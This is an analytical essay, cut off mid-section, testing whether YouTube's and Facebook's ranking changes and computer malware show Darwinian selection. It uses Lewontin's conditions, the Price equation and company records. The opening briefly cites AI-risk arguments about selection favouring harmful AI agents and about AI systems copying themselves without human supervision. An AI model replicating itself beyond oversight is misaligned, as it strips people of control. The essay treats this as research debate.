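# Recommender Algorithms and Self-Spreading Software as Evidence of Selection in Technology

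## What counts as selection in a technology

Selection occurs when variants in a population leave different numbers of copies because they differ in a heritable trait, making that trait more common or rarer in the population. Variants are differing versions of an organism, program, algorithm or product. Biologists developed the idea of selection for living things, and economists have long used it to describe how firms and products rise and fall. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have recently extended it to AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. They argue that competition will spread agents with harmful traits, and they point to older technologies in which selection seems to have acted already.

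Social media feeds are the usual example. A recommender is the algorithm that chooses and orders what each user sees. Engagement is measured user activity, such as clicks, viewing time, likes, comments and shares. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that addictive content formats and algorithms that raise engagement are "selected" and further fine-tuned, while those that fail to hold attention disappear. They also argue that platforms that refuse to use addictive designs lose out to platforms that do, and they call this dynamic "survival of the most addictive."

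The other example is malware, software written to act against the interests of the owner of the machine it runs on. A virus spreads by attaching copies of itself to other programs or documents. A worm copies itself from machine to machine without a host program. A botnet is a set of infected machines that an operator controls. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich doubt much of what Hendrycks predicts for AI, but they too cite computer viruses when they describe the case that would worry them, AI systems that copy themselves without human supervision.

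The claim about selection in feeds is that a population of designs changed because the addictive ones left more copies than the others. This is a stronger claim than the everyday one, in which a company selects a design whenever it picks one. Testing it requires knowing, for each case, what varied, what the copies inherited, what counted as success, and who controlled the copying.

### Lewontin's three conditions

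Hendrycks and his co-authors base their claim on three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. In the version in *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970), individuals in a population differ (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (inheritance).

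One of Lewontin's own examples, two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use, shows why the process needs all three conditions. If one strain divides every 20 minutes and the other every 30, and the flask starts with equal numbers of each, then after an hour the fast strain has multiplied eightfold and the slow strain fourfold. Fast cells now make up two thirds of the population instead of half. Removing any one of the conditions prevents a lasting shift. With only one strain in the flask, the cells multiply but the make-up of the population doesn't change. If both strains divide every 20 minutes, the mixture stays half and half. If a cell's speed doesn't affect its daughters' speed, fast cells still leave more daughters, but those daughters are no faster than any others, so the gain is lost with each generation.

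The organisms in that flask have enough food, and Lewontin concluded that selection does not require a struggle over scarce resources. The same holds for products, since an app can lose market share to a rival while its own audience grows. He also left the mechanism of inheritance open, so it can be genetic or cultural. A company that builds this year's recommender from last year's code therefore meets the inheritance condition. Boudry and Friederich accept that many markets meet all three conditions. Products vary, most of them descend from earlier products, and buyers decide which lines continue.

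So many processes meet the conditions for selection that the conditions do little to tell them apart. Boudry and Friederich adopt the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that a process can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions, including how faithfully copies resemble the original and how far success depends on a variant's own characteristics instead of luck. They consider most computer viruses only marginally Darwinian because, in their view, the viruses reproduce at different rates but nothing supplies new variation.

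Selection can continue only while there is variation to select from. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) distinguishes subset selection, which removes some members of a population and keeps the rest, from generative selection, in which the survivors also produce imperfect copies. Bankruptcies among a fixed group of firms are subset selection. Each round reduces the variation, and the process stops when only one kind is left. Generative selection can continue indefinitely because imperfect copying keeps adding variation. A company that tries three versions of a feed and keeps one has carried out one round of subset selection, and someone has to write new versions before there can be a second.

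### The Price equation

Meeting the conditions shows that selection can occur. How much of a particular change it accounts for is a matter of measurement, and the standard tool is an equation that George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory, published in 1970. It splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

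- z is the value of the trait in one variant. z̄ is the average of z across the population, with each variant weighted by its share, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one period to the next.
- w is the factor by which a variant's numbers grow over the period, and w̄ is the weighted average of w. Dividing w by w̄ gives the variant's fitness, the rate at which it is copied or kept in use relative to the others.
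- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and trait: the average of w times z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive when variants with more of the trait grow faster.
- Δz is the change in the trait within one variant over the period, and E(wΔz) is the weighted average of w times that change.

A variant that starts with share q ends with share qw/w̄, so the new average trait is the sum of (qw/w̄)(z + Δz) over all variants. Subtracting the old average, the sum of qz, leaves two parts. The terms containing z combine into the covariance of w and z divided by w̄, which measures sorting among variants. The terms containing Δz measure change within variants.

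Four hypothetical apps have equal audiences but differ in how much of the feed consists of posts from accounts the user does not follow.

| App | Strangers' posts in the feed | Growth factor | Share of audience before | Share of audience after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 0.8 | 25% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 0.9 | 25% | 22.5% |
| C | 50% | 1.1 | 25% | 27.5% |
| D | 100% | 1.2 | 25% | 30% |

The average share of strangers' posts, weighted by audience, starts at 42.5%. The average growth factor is 1, so the total audience stays the same and only its distribution across the apps changes. If no app changes its feed, the new average is 0.2 × 0 + 0.225 × 20 + 0.275 × 50 + 0.3 × 100, or 48.25%. The increase of 5.75 points comes from sorting alone and equals the covariance.

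Now suppose A, B and C each raise their share of strangers' posts by ten points during the same period, while D, already at 100%, stays there. The within-app part is (0.8 × 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 1.1 × 10 + 1.2 × 0)/4, or 7 points. The average reaches 55.25%. Of the total rise of 12.75 points, 55% came from apps that changed and 45% from audiences that moved. An observer who saw only the start and the end might wrongly attribute the whole rise to the survival of the apps with the most strangers' posts.

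With the same figures but no inheritance, the average would not change. Suppose every app drew its feed afresh each period, so that each of the four came out at 42.5% on average, whatever it had been before. The covariance would still be 5.75 points, but the within-app part would be minus 5.75 and cancel it.

Real industries can look much like the second version of the example. Dosi, Moschella and Tamagni (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth across US and Europe*, divided productivity growth in the manufacturing industries of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States into change within firms and shifts of market share between them. Change within firms contributed more. Selection was weak in all four countries, though it acted more strongly on small and medium-sized firms. Manufacturing is very different from social media, but the finding is a reason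 not to assume that a competitive market improves, or worsens, mainly by replacing its members. The method also applies to software. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* uses the Price equation to separate selection from the changes people make when they rework each other's contributions in open online projects.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, observes that Price's equation contains no reference to genetics or biology, and he treats it as the formal justification for applying Lewontin's conditions to AI. But as Gardner (2020) explains in *Price's equation made clear*, the equation follows from definitions alone, so it holds for any two populations whatever happened between them, even if no selection took place. Critics have compared it to a footballer's plan to win the next match by scoring more goals than the other team.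 Gardner accepts the comparison but still defends the equation, because someone who does not know the aim of the game learns something important from that answer. On his reading, the equation defines selection but does not predict where it will occur, so that has to be established with evidence.

The covariance also doesn't show that the trait caused the growth. Hodgson and Knudsen insist that selection is always a causal claim, and they use "sorting", a term from earlier biologists, for bare differences in survival. In their example, a wolverine that catches the slowest reindeer in a herd and an avalanche that happens to bury the same animals leave the same survivors, but only the wolverine kills reindeer because they are slow. Price similarly denied that picking at random is selection in *The Nature of Selection*, written around 1971 and published in 1995. Gardner excludes luck by using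 expected growth instead of actual growth. In the invented example, app D may have grown because it had the largest advertising budget. The 5.75 points would then be the same, but they would reflect sorting without selection for strangers' posts.

### Who controls the copying

Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what makes some variants succeed. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. Applied to technology in general, breeder selection means that people decide which variants to copy and by what criterion, while ecosystem selection means that the environment determines which variants multiply, without anyone choosing them.

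The distinction matters because the two can produce opposite traits by the same logic. Boudry and Friederich give the example of dog breeders, who have often refused to let aggressive animals reproduce. Many breeds are therefore meek and obedient, even though all of Lewontin's conditions hold. Fighting dogs come from the same kind of process with a different criterion. We therefore can't tell much about whether the outcome is harmful from the fact that selection occurred, unless we also know who applied which criterion. Boudry and Friederich add that a domesticated population need not be safe, since breeders may want something dangerous.

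In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin described unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals and thereby change the breed without meaning to. It falls between methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a planned result, and selection in nature. A company that keeps whichever version of its feed holds users longest resembles the unconscious breeder. It chose the measure and makes every decision about copying, but it may never have decided that the feed should become angrier, shorter or more repetitive, if those traits happen to do well on that measure.

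Competition between companies is less like a breeder's deliberate selection. Customers choose products and managers choose strategies, but the resulting pattern across the industry need not match anyone's choice. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that in bankruptcy, managers' deliberate decisions lead to a firm's failure, but no single person or group decides which firms remain in the market. A computer worm that spreads on its own after its author has lost interest is even less like a breeder's selection.

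Placing a real case on this scale takes judgment. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the breeder and ecosystem categories useful but warn that they will be hard to use for governance until someone turns them into measurable thresholds. For existing technologies, two observable facts help considerably: whether anyone can stop the copying and whether anyone can change the measure of success. A company can do both with its own recommender but neither with its competitors', so the same feed can be under breeder selection inside the firm and under something closer to ecosystem selection in the market.

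### Correlated traits

Selection on one trait can change another. Price gives the example of a prospector who collects samples of a mineral in which gold and silver occur together. Only the gold is easy to see, so the prospector chooses samples by their gold and ends up with more silver too. Silver is a correlated trait here, meaning that it changes because it is linked to the trait under selection, though nothing selects for it directly.

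The four apps can show the same effect. Suppose that 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the videos on A, B, C and D run for less than a minute, and that users choose apps only for the strangers' posts, regardless of video length. The audience-weighted average share of short videos still rises, from 35% to 38.5%, because the apps with more strangers' posts also have more short videos. The covariance between growth and the share of short videos is positive, and we cannot tell from it that length had no influence on users' choices. Finding out requires separating the two traits, for example by showing some users longer videos from strangers and others shorter videos from the accounts they follow.

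Harm in a technology could well be a correlated trait. If users come back for novelty, and novel posts are more often false, a company that selects for return visits will spread falsehood even though neither the company nor its users want it. The remedy would differ from the one for a trait that users or companies reward directly, because a company could in principle break the link between novelty and falsehood and keep the return visits.

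Breeders are most exposed to this when they cannot see what they are breeding. Darwin wrote that man can act only on "external and visible characters". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) raise the same difficulty for AI in *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that people will judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and that such testing can miss rare catastrophic failures.

### The unit that is selected

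Any claim about selection assumes a population. Gardner lists four things that must be specified before the covariance is meaningful: the unit of selection (the things that succeed or fail), the arena (the set they belong to), the character under selection (the trait) and the target (the measure of success). In social media, the unit could be a post, a version of an algorithm, a product or a firm. Posts succeed when users share them, versions when engineers keep them, products when people use them, and firms when they earn enough to continue. Hendrycks and co-authors move between content formats, algorithms and platforms within a few sentences when they make their claim, but evidence about one of these does not automatically support a claim about another.

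Philosophers of biology make a related distinction between replicators, which are the things that get copied, and interactors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes an interactor as an entity that interacts as a whole with its environment, in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. Hodgson and Knudsen treat firms as interactors and habits and routines as replicators. For an app, the interactor might be the product that users open, and the replicator might be the code or design that later products reuse. A replicator can spread even when its interactor fails, as when a firm closes but its rivals copy its best idea.

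The choice of unit determines which part of the Price equation a change falls under. Suppose app C went from 50% to 60% strangers' posts because its engineers ran an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. They tested five versions of the recommender and chose the one that kept users on the app longest. This is change within an app if the units are apps, but selection of the breeder kind if the units are versions of the recommender. Both accounts are correct, so even when firms changed from within, selection may still have occurred among smaller units, such as versions of their software.

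Selection at one level can also oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes a fungus, *Aspergillus*, in which a mutant particle inside the cell multiplies at the expense of the normal one. A fungus that carries only the mutant dies. Selection therefore favors the mutant among particles but not among whole fungi, and the population keeps a mixture of the two particles. The same could happen in a feed if the posts that won the competition for attention also drove users off the product in the long run. Counting the winning posts would then give the wrong answer about which products survive.

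### Other reasons why a technology spreads

A trait can become common in a technology without any selection. This can happen in at least four ways, which leave different traces.

Engineers may design a feature, expect it to work and put it into every copy of the product at once, so there are never two variants to select between. Boudry and Friederich regard this kind of foresight as the most important difference between technological change and Darwinian evolution. They note that aircraft improved partly by trial and error, but also because their designers understood some aerodynamics. Designed variants can still undergo selection if their results determine whether they spread, because Lewontin's conditions don't depend on where a variant came from. Dated plans, the number of versions engineers built and the treatment of versions that scored badly can help distinguish selection from design.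 If a company launches a feature despite poor test results because its executives believe in it, the feature spreads by design. A long list of abandoned versions that all scored lower than the surviving one suggests selection.

Learning by a single system is easy to mistake for selection because both respond to feedback. A recommender that adjusts itself after every click can drift towards sensational posts even if only one copy of it exists. Hodgson and Knudsen distinguish selection, which changes the makeup of a population without changing its members, from learning, which changes a member without adding or removing any. Price did count trial-and-error learning as a form of selection, and a recommender's possible responses can be treated as a population. But selection among these much smaller units does not show which recommenders get copied. The direct test is to follow one system over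 time, or to freeze it. If a frozen recommender stops drifting, it had been learning. If the average across services keeps moving after each service has stopped adjusting, users are moving between services.

The speed at which a trait spreads also helps show whether sorting among fixed products explains it. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares several kinds of adaptation in a mathematical model of a population whose environment has changed. If each lineage's behaviour is fixed, the population adapts only as the lineages that already behave well come to outnumber the rest, which can take arbitrarily long if they were rare at the start. If individuals learn and pass on what they have learned, the time no longer depends on how rare those lineages were. So sorting among fixed products is a poor explanation when a rare trait becomes nearly universal before many products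 have gained or lost much audience.

Imitation is harder to classify. Hendrycks counts it as a form of inheritance and gives the example of rivals that copied TikTok's short clips. Boudry and Friederich see such copying as a complication, because features that pass between competitors tangle the lines of descent on which selection acts. Part of the dispute depends on the unit of selection. If the unit is the product, copying a rival's feature only changes an existing product. If the unit is the feature, each adoption is a new copy, and the feature may spread by selection even though no product has died. This requires that others copy the feature because it succeeds. Microsoft's browser Edge uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, which Hendrycks interprets as Chrome's success in spreading its information. That interpretation holds up if Microsoft adopted the technology because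 it worked better. If companies simply follow the market leader, we would expect them to copy its useless features about as readily as its useful ones, and to keep copying when their own tests show no gain.

The last possibility is a common outside cause. Faster phones and cheaper mobile data could push all apps towards video in the same years, whether or not they were growing. We would then expect successful and unsuccessful products to change together, and earlier in countries where cheap data arrived earlier. An outside cause can also affect a product's growth without changing the trait. Hendrycks describes the history of web browsers as evolution, but also mentions that Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer and that some websites required it. A browser with that backing can spread regardless of its features, so all of them will look fit.

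An A/B test controls for outside causes better than any history of the market can, because users are assigned to versions at random and a change in phone prices or advertising affects both groups equally. Any difference in engagement between the groups must then come from the difference between the versions. However, the test does not show that engagement decided which version the company kept. Showing that requires comparing the company's launch decisions with its test scores, including cases where it rejected the higher-scoring version.

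## YouTube's change from counting clicks to counting watch time

In March 2012 YouTube began ranking its suggestions by how long they would keep people watching instead of how many clicks they would attract. Its managers and engineers have described that decision, and many tests since, in enough detail for outsiders to compare some of the changes that scored well with the changes the company kept.

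### How a recommender ranks videos

YouTube has billions of videos, too many to score on every visit. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, divide a large video service's recommendation process into four stages. The system first gathers a short list of candidates. A model then predicts how the user would respond to each one, such as whether they would click and how long they would watch. A formula combines these predictions into a single score for each candidate, and the system sorts the candidates by score. Finally, extra rules adjust the order for other aims, such as variety.

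The simplest formula is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The sum includes every action the model predicts, and the system shows the videos with the highest scores. The model estimates the probabilities from data on past behaviour. The weights reflect what the company wants, and engineers set them by hand or with a program that searches for the weights that give the best results. The formula also covers watch time if each minute watched counts as a separate action with a weight of one, because the probabilities that the user watches the first minute, the second minute and so on add up to the expected number of minutes watched.

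In an invented example, video A has a misleading thumbnail that many people click, but they soon leave. Fewer people click video B, which has a plain title, but those who do keep watching.

| Video | Chance of a click | Average minutes after a click | Click score | Watch-time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| B | 5% | 6 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

For the same users, video A ranks first under a click objective and video B ranks first under a watch-time objective. A company can also combine the two objectives. If a click counts for 1 and a minute of watch time for w, A scores 0.12 + 0.06w and B scores 0.05 + 0.30w, so B overtakes A when a minute counts for more than about 0.29 clicks.

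### The switch in 2012

Real videos like A did well on YouTube before 2012. In its announcement of the change, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube admitted that its search and suggestions had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, even if they did not keep viewers engaged, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) describes a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on one video after another and finds only people in their bedrooms talking about the match. YouTube counted each of those clicks as a success. It says its staff recognised the problem in 2011.

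The fullest account of what followed is *Stretch*, a chapter by Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, and Cristos Goodrow, its vice president of engineering, in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (Wojcicki and Goodrow, 2018). They recall an email that Goodrow sent to YouTube's leaders in September 2011 with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". To make his case, he imagined two videos about tying a bow tie, a one-minute video that teaches it clearly and a ten-minute video that is full of jokes and may not teach it at all. Colleagues from Google Search wanted to show the first, but Goodrow wanted to show the second. He argued that viewers were "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a long video than all of a one-minute video, an assumption that YouTube later had to qualify.

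Goodrow's colleagues also had practical objections. Views, the figure that users and creators cared about, would fall. Revenue would fall too, at least at first, because advertisements ran only before videos and viewers would start fewer videos. It took Goodrow six months to win the argument, and YouTube launched the new ranking on 15 March 2012.

YouTube acknowledged in 2021 that views dropped by 20% immediately after it switched from counting clicks to counting watch time. Selection under the old measure therefore cannot have produced the switch, because YouTube would have rejected this version if it had still been keeping whichever one brought the most views. People changed the criterion because of an argument about the company's purpose, and selection under the new criterion came afterwards.

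Whether total viewing time rose or fell is less clear. YouTube reported in 2012 that it rose immediately and kept rising, but gave no figure. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* claimed that it fell along with views, even though the average time per video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. If views fell by 20% and each lasted about 17% longer, total time would be down by roughly 7%. But the two figures may not cover the same period, and Softpedia reported that views began falling in January, before the launch. Softpedia also seems to have inferred the fall in total time from the fall in views, so its report is weak evidence against YouTube's.

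YouTube soon used watch time in other decisions. In September 2012 it gave more of its partners the option of custom thumbnails, after months of testing how these affected watch time and engagement (YouTube 2012). In October it began adjusting its search ranking to favour watch time, after experiments whose results it summarised as "less clicking, more watching".

### A billion hours a day

In November 2012 YouTube's leaders set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, ten times the level then. In *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*, Efrati put the target at about 20% of the time people spent watching television. From then on, Wojcicki and Goodrow write, the company measured the effect of every change on watch time. Engineers looked for improvements as small as 0.2%. They found about 150 in 2016 alone, and the company needed nearly all of them to reach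 the goal, which it did that autumn. Goodrow (2017) announced the result in *You know what's cool?* the following February.

If each of those 150 changes had raised watch time by just 0.2%, and the effects had multiplied, the total increase would have been about 35%. The recommender may not account for the whole tenfold increase, however. Wojcicki points out that daily watch time is the number of viewers multiplied by the average time each one spends, and YouTube's research showed more room for growth in the number of viewers.

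Around 2015, YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, such as one called "World's Worst Parents" whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, the change had cut watch time by half a percent. Managers kept the change anyway, and within three months watch time had recovered and then risen. If YouTube had kept whichever version had the most watch time after three weeks, it would have brought the tabloid videos back. The length of a test is therefore part of the selection criterion, because a change that lowers watch time at first may raise it later.

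### Adding satisfaction

By 2015 YouTube had also begun to use measures of satisfaction, because people can spend the same amount of time watching and feel very differently about it afterwards. Goodrow, for example, has admitted to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube asks some users to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five.

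The new measure can reverse a ranking again. Suppose a third invented video, C, has the same 5% chance of a click as B but holds viewers for eight minutes. C ranks above B on watch time, with 0.40 minutes to B's 0.30. But if people who would give four or five stars account for 25% of C's viewing time and 80% of B's, B ranks above C on valued watch time, with 0.24 minutes to C's 0.10.

Most people never fill in a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict the answers they would give. YouTube keeps some real answers out of the training data and checks the model's predictions against them. This check covers only people who answered, and those who ignore surveys may feel differently about what they watch.

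YouTube does not rely on satisfaction alone either, because some viewers are very happy with videos that claim the Earth is flat, which the company does not want to recommend. It has human evaluators rate videos for misinformation and trains a model on their judgments. In 2019 it began demoting what it calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules. People in the United States then spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to.

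How much watch time still matters to YouTube has become a legal question. Fortune (2019) reported that in April 2019 YouTube would not say whether it had abandoned the measure. According to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026), Goodrow told the jury in a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction in February 2026 that "YouTube is not designed to maximise time", while the plaintiff's lawyer showed him company documents that made engagement a priority. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube appealed against the verdict in July. The engineers' papers suggest that Goodrow's statement is true in a narrow sense, because YouTube now measures other things too, though it still measures time.

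### What YouTube has published since 2016

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) is the best-known description of the system, but it is now ten years old. It describes one neural network that chose candidate videos and another that ranked them, generally by a simple function of the watch time expected each time YouTube showed a video. Covington and colleagues wrote that ranking by clicks often promoted deceptive videos that people did not finish. They constantly adjusted the ranking objective in response to A/B tests. They also used these tests to make the final decision on any new model, because a model that did well on stored data did not always do well with live users.

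By 2024 YouTube had replaced its hand-designed ranking formula with one that a model learns. For each video, Wu and colleagues estimate the probability that a user who looks at it will click (p_click) and the probability that the user will leave the list altogether (p_leave). They then rank videos by

p_click / (p_click + p_leave) × lift

The fraction is the chance that a user who either clicks or leaves will click. The lift is the expected long-term satisfaction if the user clicks, minus the expected long-term satisfaction if the user leaves. Subtracting the second figure matters because people who leave a page often come back to YouTube by another route. YouTube also sets minimum levels for secondary objectives, so that raising the main one cannot push them too low.

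YouTube has since added a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to the system. In *PLUM*, He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) adapted a version of Google's Gemini to propose candidate videos. For long videos, users clicked its suggestions 42% more often than those of the best existing model, but watched for 28% less time per view. Together, these changes give about 2% more watch time per suggestion shown, so the two models were almost equal by the 2016 standard. Compared with giving the old model the same number of extra slots, adding the new one raised views of long videos by 0.80% and satisfaction by 0.06%, and YouTube put it into use.

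The most recent account, *Tokens are All You Need* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), uses "Online Satisfied Engagement" to evaluate new versions of the system. This measure combines prolonged watching with positive actions such as likes and saves. A more compact representation of video content raised it by between 0.06% and 0.09% across the site. The importance the system gives each signal varies between people, and even for the same person over time, according to Todd Beaupré, a director at YouTube quoted by PPC Land. Time spent may be a more useful signal when someone watches on a television, and a like or dislike when someone watches on a phone, where it takes less effort.

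### Training, testing and competition

User behaviour changes YouTube's recommender in three ways: YouTube trains its models on that behaviour, YouTube uses it to decide A/B tests, and people choose YouTube over other services. Any of the three could increase viewing time.

Training changes a recommender fastest. Wu and colleagues' ranking model learns continuously from what users did in the past few days. Since people can click only on what the system shows them, the model learns partly from the results of its own earlier choices. To reduce this bias, the engineers occasionally move a random candidate to the top of the list. Training changes a model without copying it, so it is a form of learning, not selection among recommenders.

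A/B testing is selection. The variants are versions of the recommender, and success is the score on the company's main measure. YouTube controls the copying by deciding which version goes from a small group of users to everyone. Versions also inherit from one another. Wu and colleagues launched the first form of their learned formula after it beat the old one by 0.21%. They then changed how the formula estimated clicks, tested the new version against the first, and launched it after finding a further gain of 0.66%. Each version inherits mostly the design of the one before, because the model keeps relearning its numerical settings from new data. Each experimental model trains on its own share of traffic, about 1%, so an A/B test compares each design together with what its model has learned.

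A recommender can inherit from more than one line of descent. He and colleagues' model started from Gemini, a general-purpose language model, and YouTube added it to a system that already had its own long history. Engineers can also discard some weak versions before anyone uses them. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, call live tests the "gold standard" but note that these tests take time, burden users and may drive some away. For the part of YouTube Music that asks new listeners about their tastes, the researchers built simulated users that reliably predicted how new versions would perform.

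In one experiment, Wu and colleagues tried a version of the recommender that treated a user's leaving the list as worth nothing. The contribution of recommendations on the page where people watch videos rose by 0.2%, but the main measure for the whole of YouTube fell by 0.46%. A team that judged versions by results on its own page would have kept this one, even though it was worse for the company.

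These reports give good evidence that test scores influence which versions YouTube keeps, but they don't show how strictly YouTube follows the scores. Engineers publish papers mostly about versions that won, and YouTube has not released a list of the versions that lost or of those it launched despite low scores. The tabloid videos are a documented exception, and there may be many others.

Competition among services could also be selection, with whole products as the variants, but there is little evidence that it favoured watch-time ranking. The clearest case in YouTube's history involved upload delays rather than recommendations. Google launched its own service, Google Videos, a month before YouTube, but uploads there took time to become available, while YouTube's appeared at once. By the time Google had fixed the delay, Wojcicki recalls, people were streaming three times as much on YouTube,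 and Google bought it for $1.65 billion.

YouTube grew after 2012. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* cites the company's figure of 50% more watch time each year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Neal Mohan, said it had recently been the leading distributor on American televisions across streaming, broadcast and cable, according to a transcript from Google's parent company, Alphabet (2025). But crediting the ranking objective with that growth would require comparing YouTube with rivals that used other objectives and were otherwise similar, for example in their stock of videos and the devices they ran on.

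### Breeding by metric

This is breeding, since YouTube's managers chose watch time, changed the measure of success more than once, and could stop any version of the software. One could therefore object that it is not evolution. *Google sues to block California's under-16 feed ban on YouTube* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's lawyers also rely on the idea that the company does the choosing. They argue that picking the next video is a form of publishing, although a legal argument is weak evidence of how the software works.

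However, breeding is still a form of selection. Goodrow chose the measure, but nobody specified in advance the 150 changes that would raise it in 2016. The engineers found them by testing. Some effects were also unplanned. Daily views fell when YouTube stopped ranking by them, but then "soared" alongside watch time over the next four years.

The objection is stronger against the claim that competition compels companies to build the most addictive feed they can. Managers had commercial reasons to choose watch time. Goodrow expected longer viewing to bring in more advertising, which would attract more creators and then more viewers. At the trial the plaintiff's lawyer pointed out that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price. But YouTube also accepted lower revenue in 2012, and it accepted lower watch time when it demoted tabloid videos. Goodrow writes that Wojcicki could have returned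 to views or chosen a revenue target when she took over in 2014. The company evidently had some freedom, but it is hard to tell how much, because the known sacrifices were small or brief, and YouTube says that "responsibility is good for business". These sacrifices don't show what its managers would do if restraint kept reducing its audience year after year.

### How creators responded

Within a day, a new ranking can change which existing videos people see, but changing which videos people make takes longer. The evidence from 2012 for this slower change is mostly anecdotal. In its announcement, YouTube mentioned that some creators had deliberately made their videos shorter, hoping more viewers would watch to the end, and that others had made theirs longer, assuming this would increase watch time.

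YouTube told both groups they were mistaken. It was ranking each video by how much it added to a viewer's whole session on the site, including the videos watched afterwards. Making a video short therefore gave it no advantage, and padding it could drive viewers away. The company advised creators to make videos people wanted to watch, and promised them more detailed figures on watch time.

Creators adapted to the measure, or at least to their guesses about it, but they made opposite changes. YouTube did not say how many creators made either change or how long they kept doing it. The creators were acting on a theory of what would work, so this was not yet selection among videos.

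Softpedia's figure of 3.95 minutes per video does not show which way creators moved on balance, because it measures viewing time, not video length. The average would rise if creators made more engaging videos, but also if they changed nothing and the recommender showed more of the videos that already held people's attention. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to compare videos that the same channels uploaded before and after March 2012, and check whether channels that changed their style gained more viewers than those that did not.

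## Facebook and X: what ranking by engagement amplifies, and what restraint costs

In January 2018, almost six years after YouTube switched to watch time, Facebook began measuring success by interactions between people, such as comments and reshares. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed documents describing what staff had since found in the posts that did well on this measure. Outside researchers have since run experiments on Facebook, X (called Twitter until July 2023) and Bluesky, a smaller network. They measured what engagement ranking adds to a feed and, in some cases, how much less people used a service when it ranked posts differently.

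### Meaningful social interactions

Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented it as a way to prioritize personal connections, according to Gizmodo's introduction to the documents. He also told users that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. Like YouTube's managers in 2012, he chose a new criterion even though he expected results on an old one to get worse.

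Facebook's formula, like YouTube's, adds up weighted responses. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents, lists the weight of each kind of response. Nieman Lab (2021) gives the original weight of reactions, which are emoji such as "love" and "angry" that users can choose instead of a like.

| Response to a post | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji | 5 at first, 0 to 2 by September 2020 |
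| Reshare | 5 (January 2018) |
| Text comment | 15 to 30, depending on length (January 2018) |

With these weights, a post with 100 likes and no comments earns 100 points, while a post with 10 likes and 10 comments earns at least 160. The listed points are the same whether the comments are congratulations or insults.

Facebook staff put together the first version of the weights in just over a month, according to an internal note from December 2017 cited in a CNN Business report carried by the television station KEYT. The note includes the question of how they could use rigorous research to weigh a like against a comment in so little time. Facebook's spokeswoman replied that the update was not a "sea change", because the feed had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She added that it was based on a significant amount of research and that the company had tested various versions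 before launch.

Both accounts can be true. Staff designed a handful of formulas quickly, and testing could then select only among those.

### What Facebook's staff found about anger

Some employees suspected early on that the reactions would cause trouble. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, quote one who warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. That December, a researcher pointed out that Zuckerberg had once suggested the angry face to a user who wanted a "dislike" button. The formula still counted an angry face as four likes, so people who used it to object to a post would get more such posts.

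Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a 2018 memo in which BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content". Political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had forced them to be more negative. If these accounts are right, the ranking changed what people posted as well as what they saw. But the complaints came from organisations that had lost reach or wanted more of it, and nobody counted how many posts changed.

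Facebook's handling of the proposed fixes is more informative about selection, because it shows which losses the company would accept. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, a change it had taken years to adopt. Merrill and Oremus report that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before.

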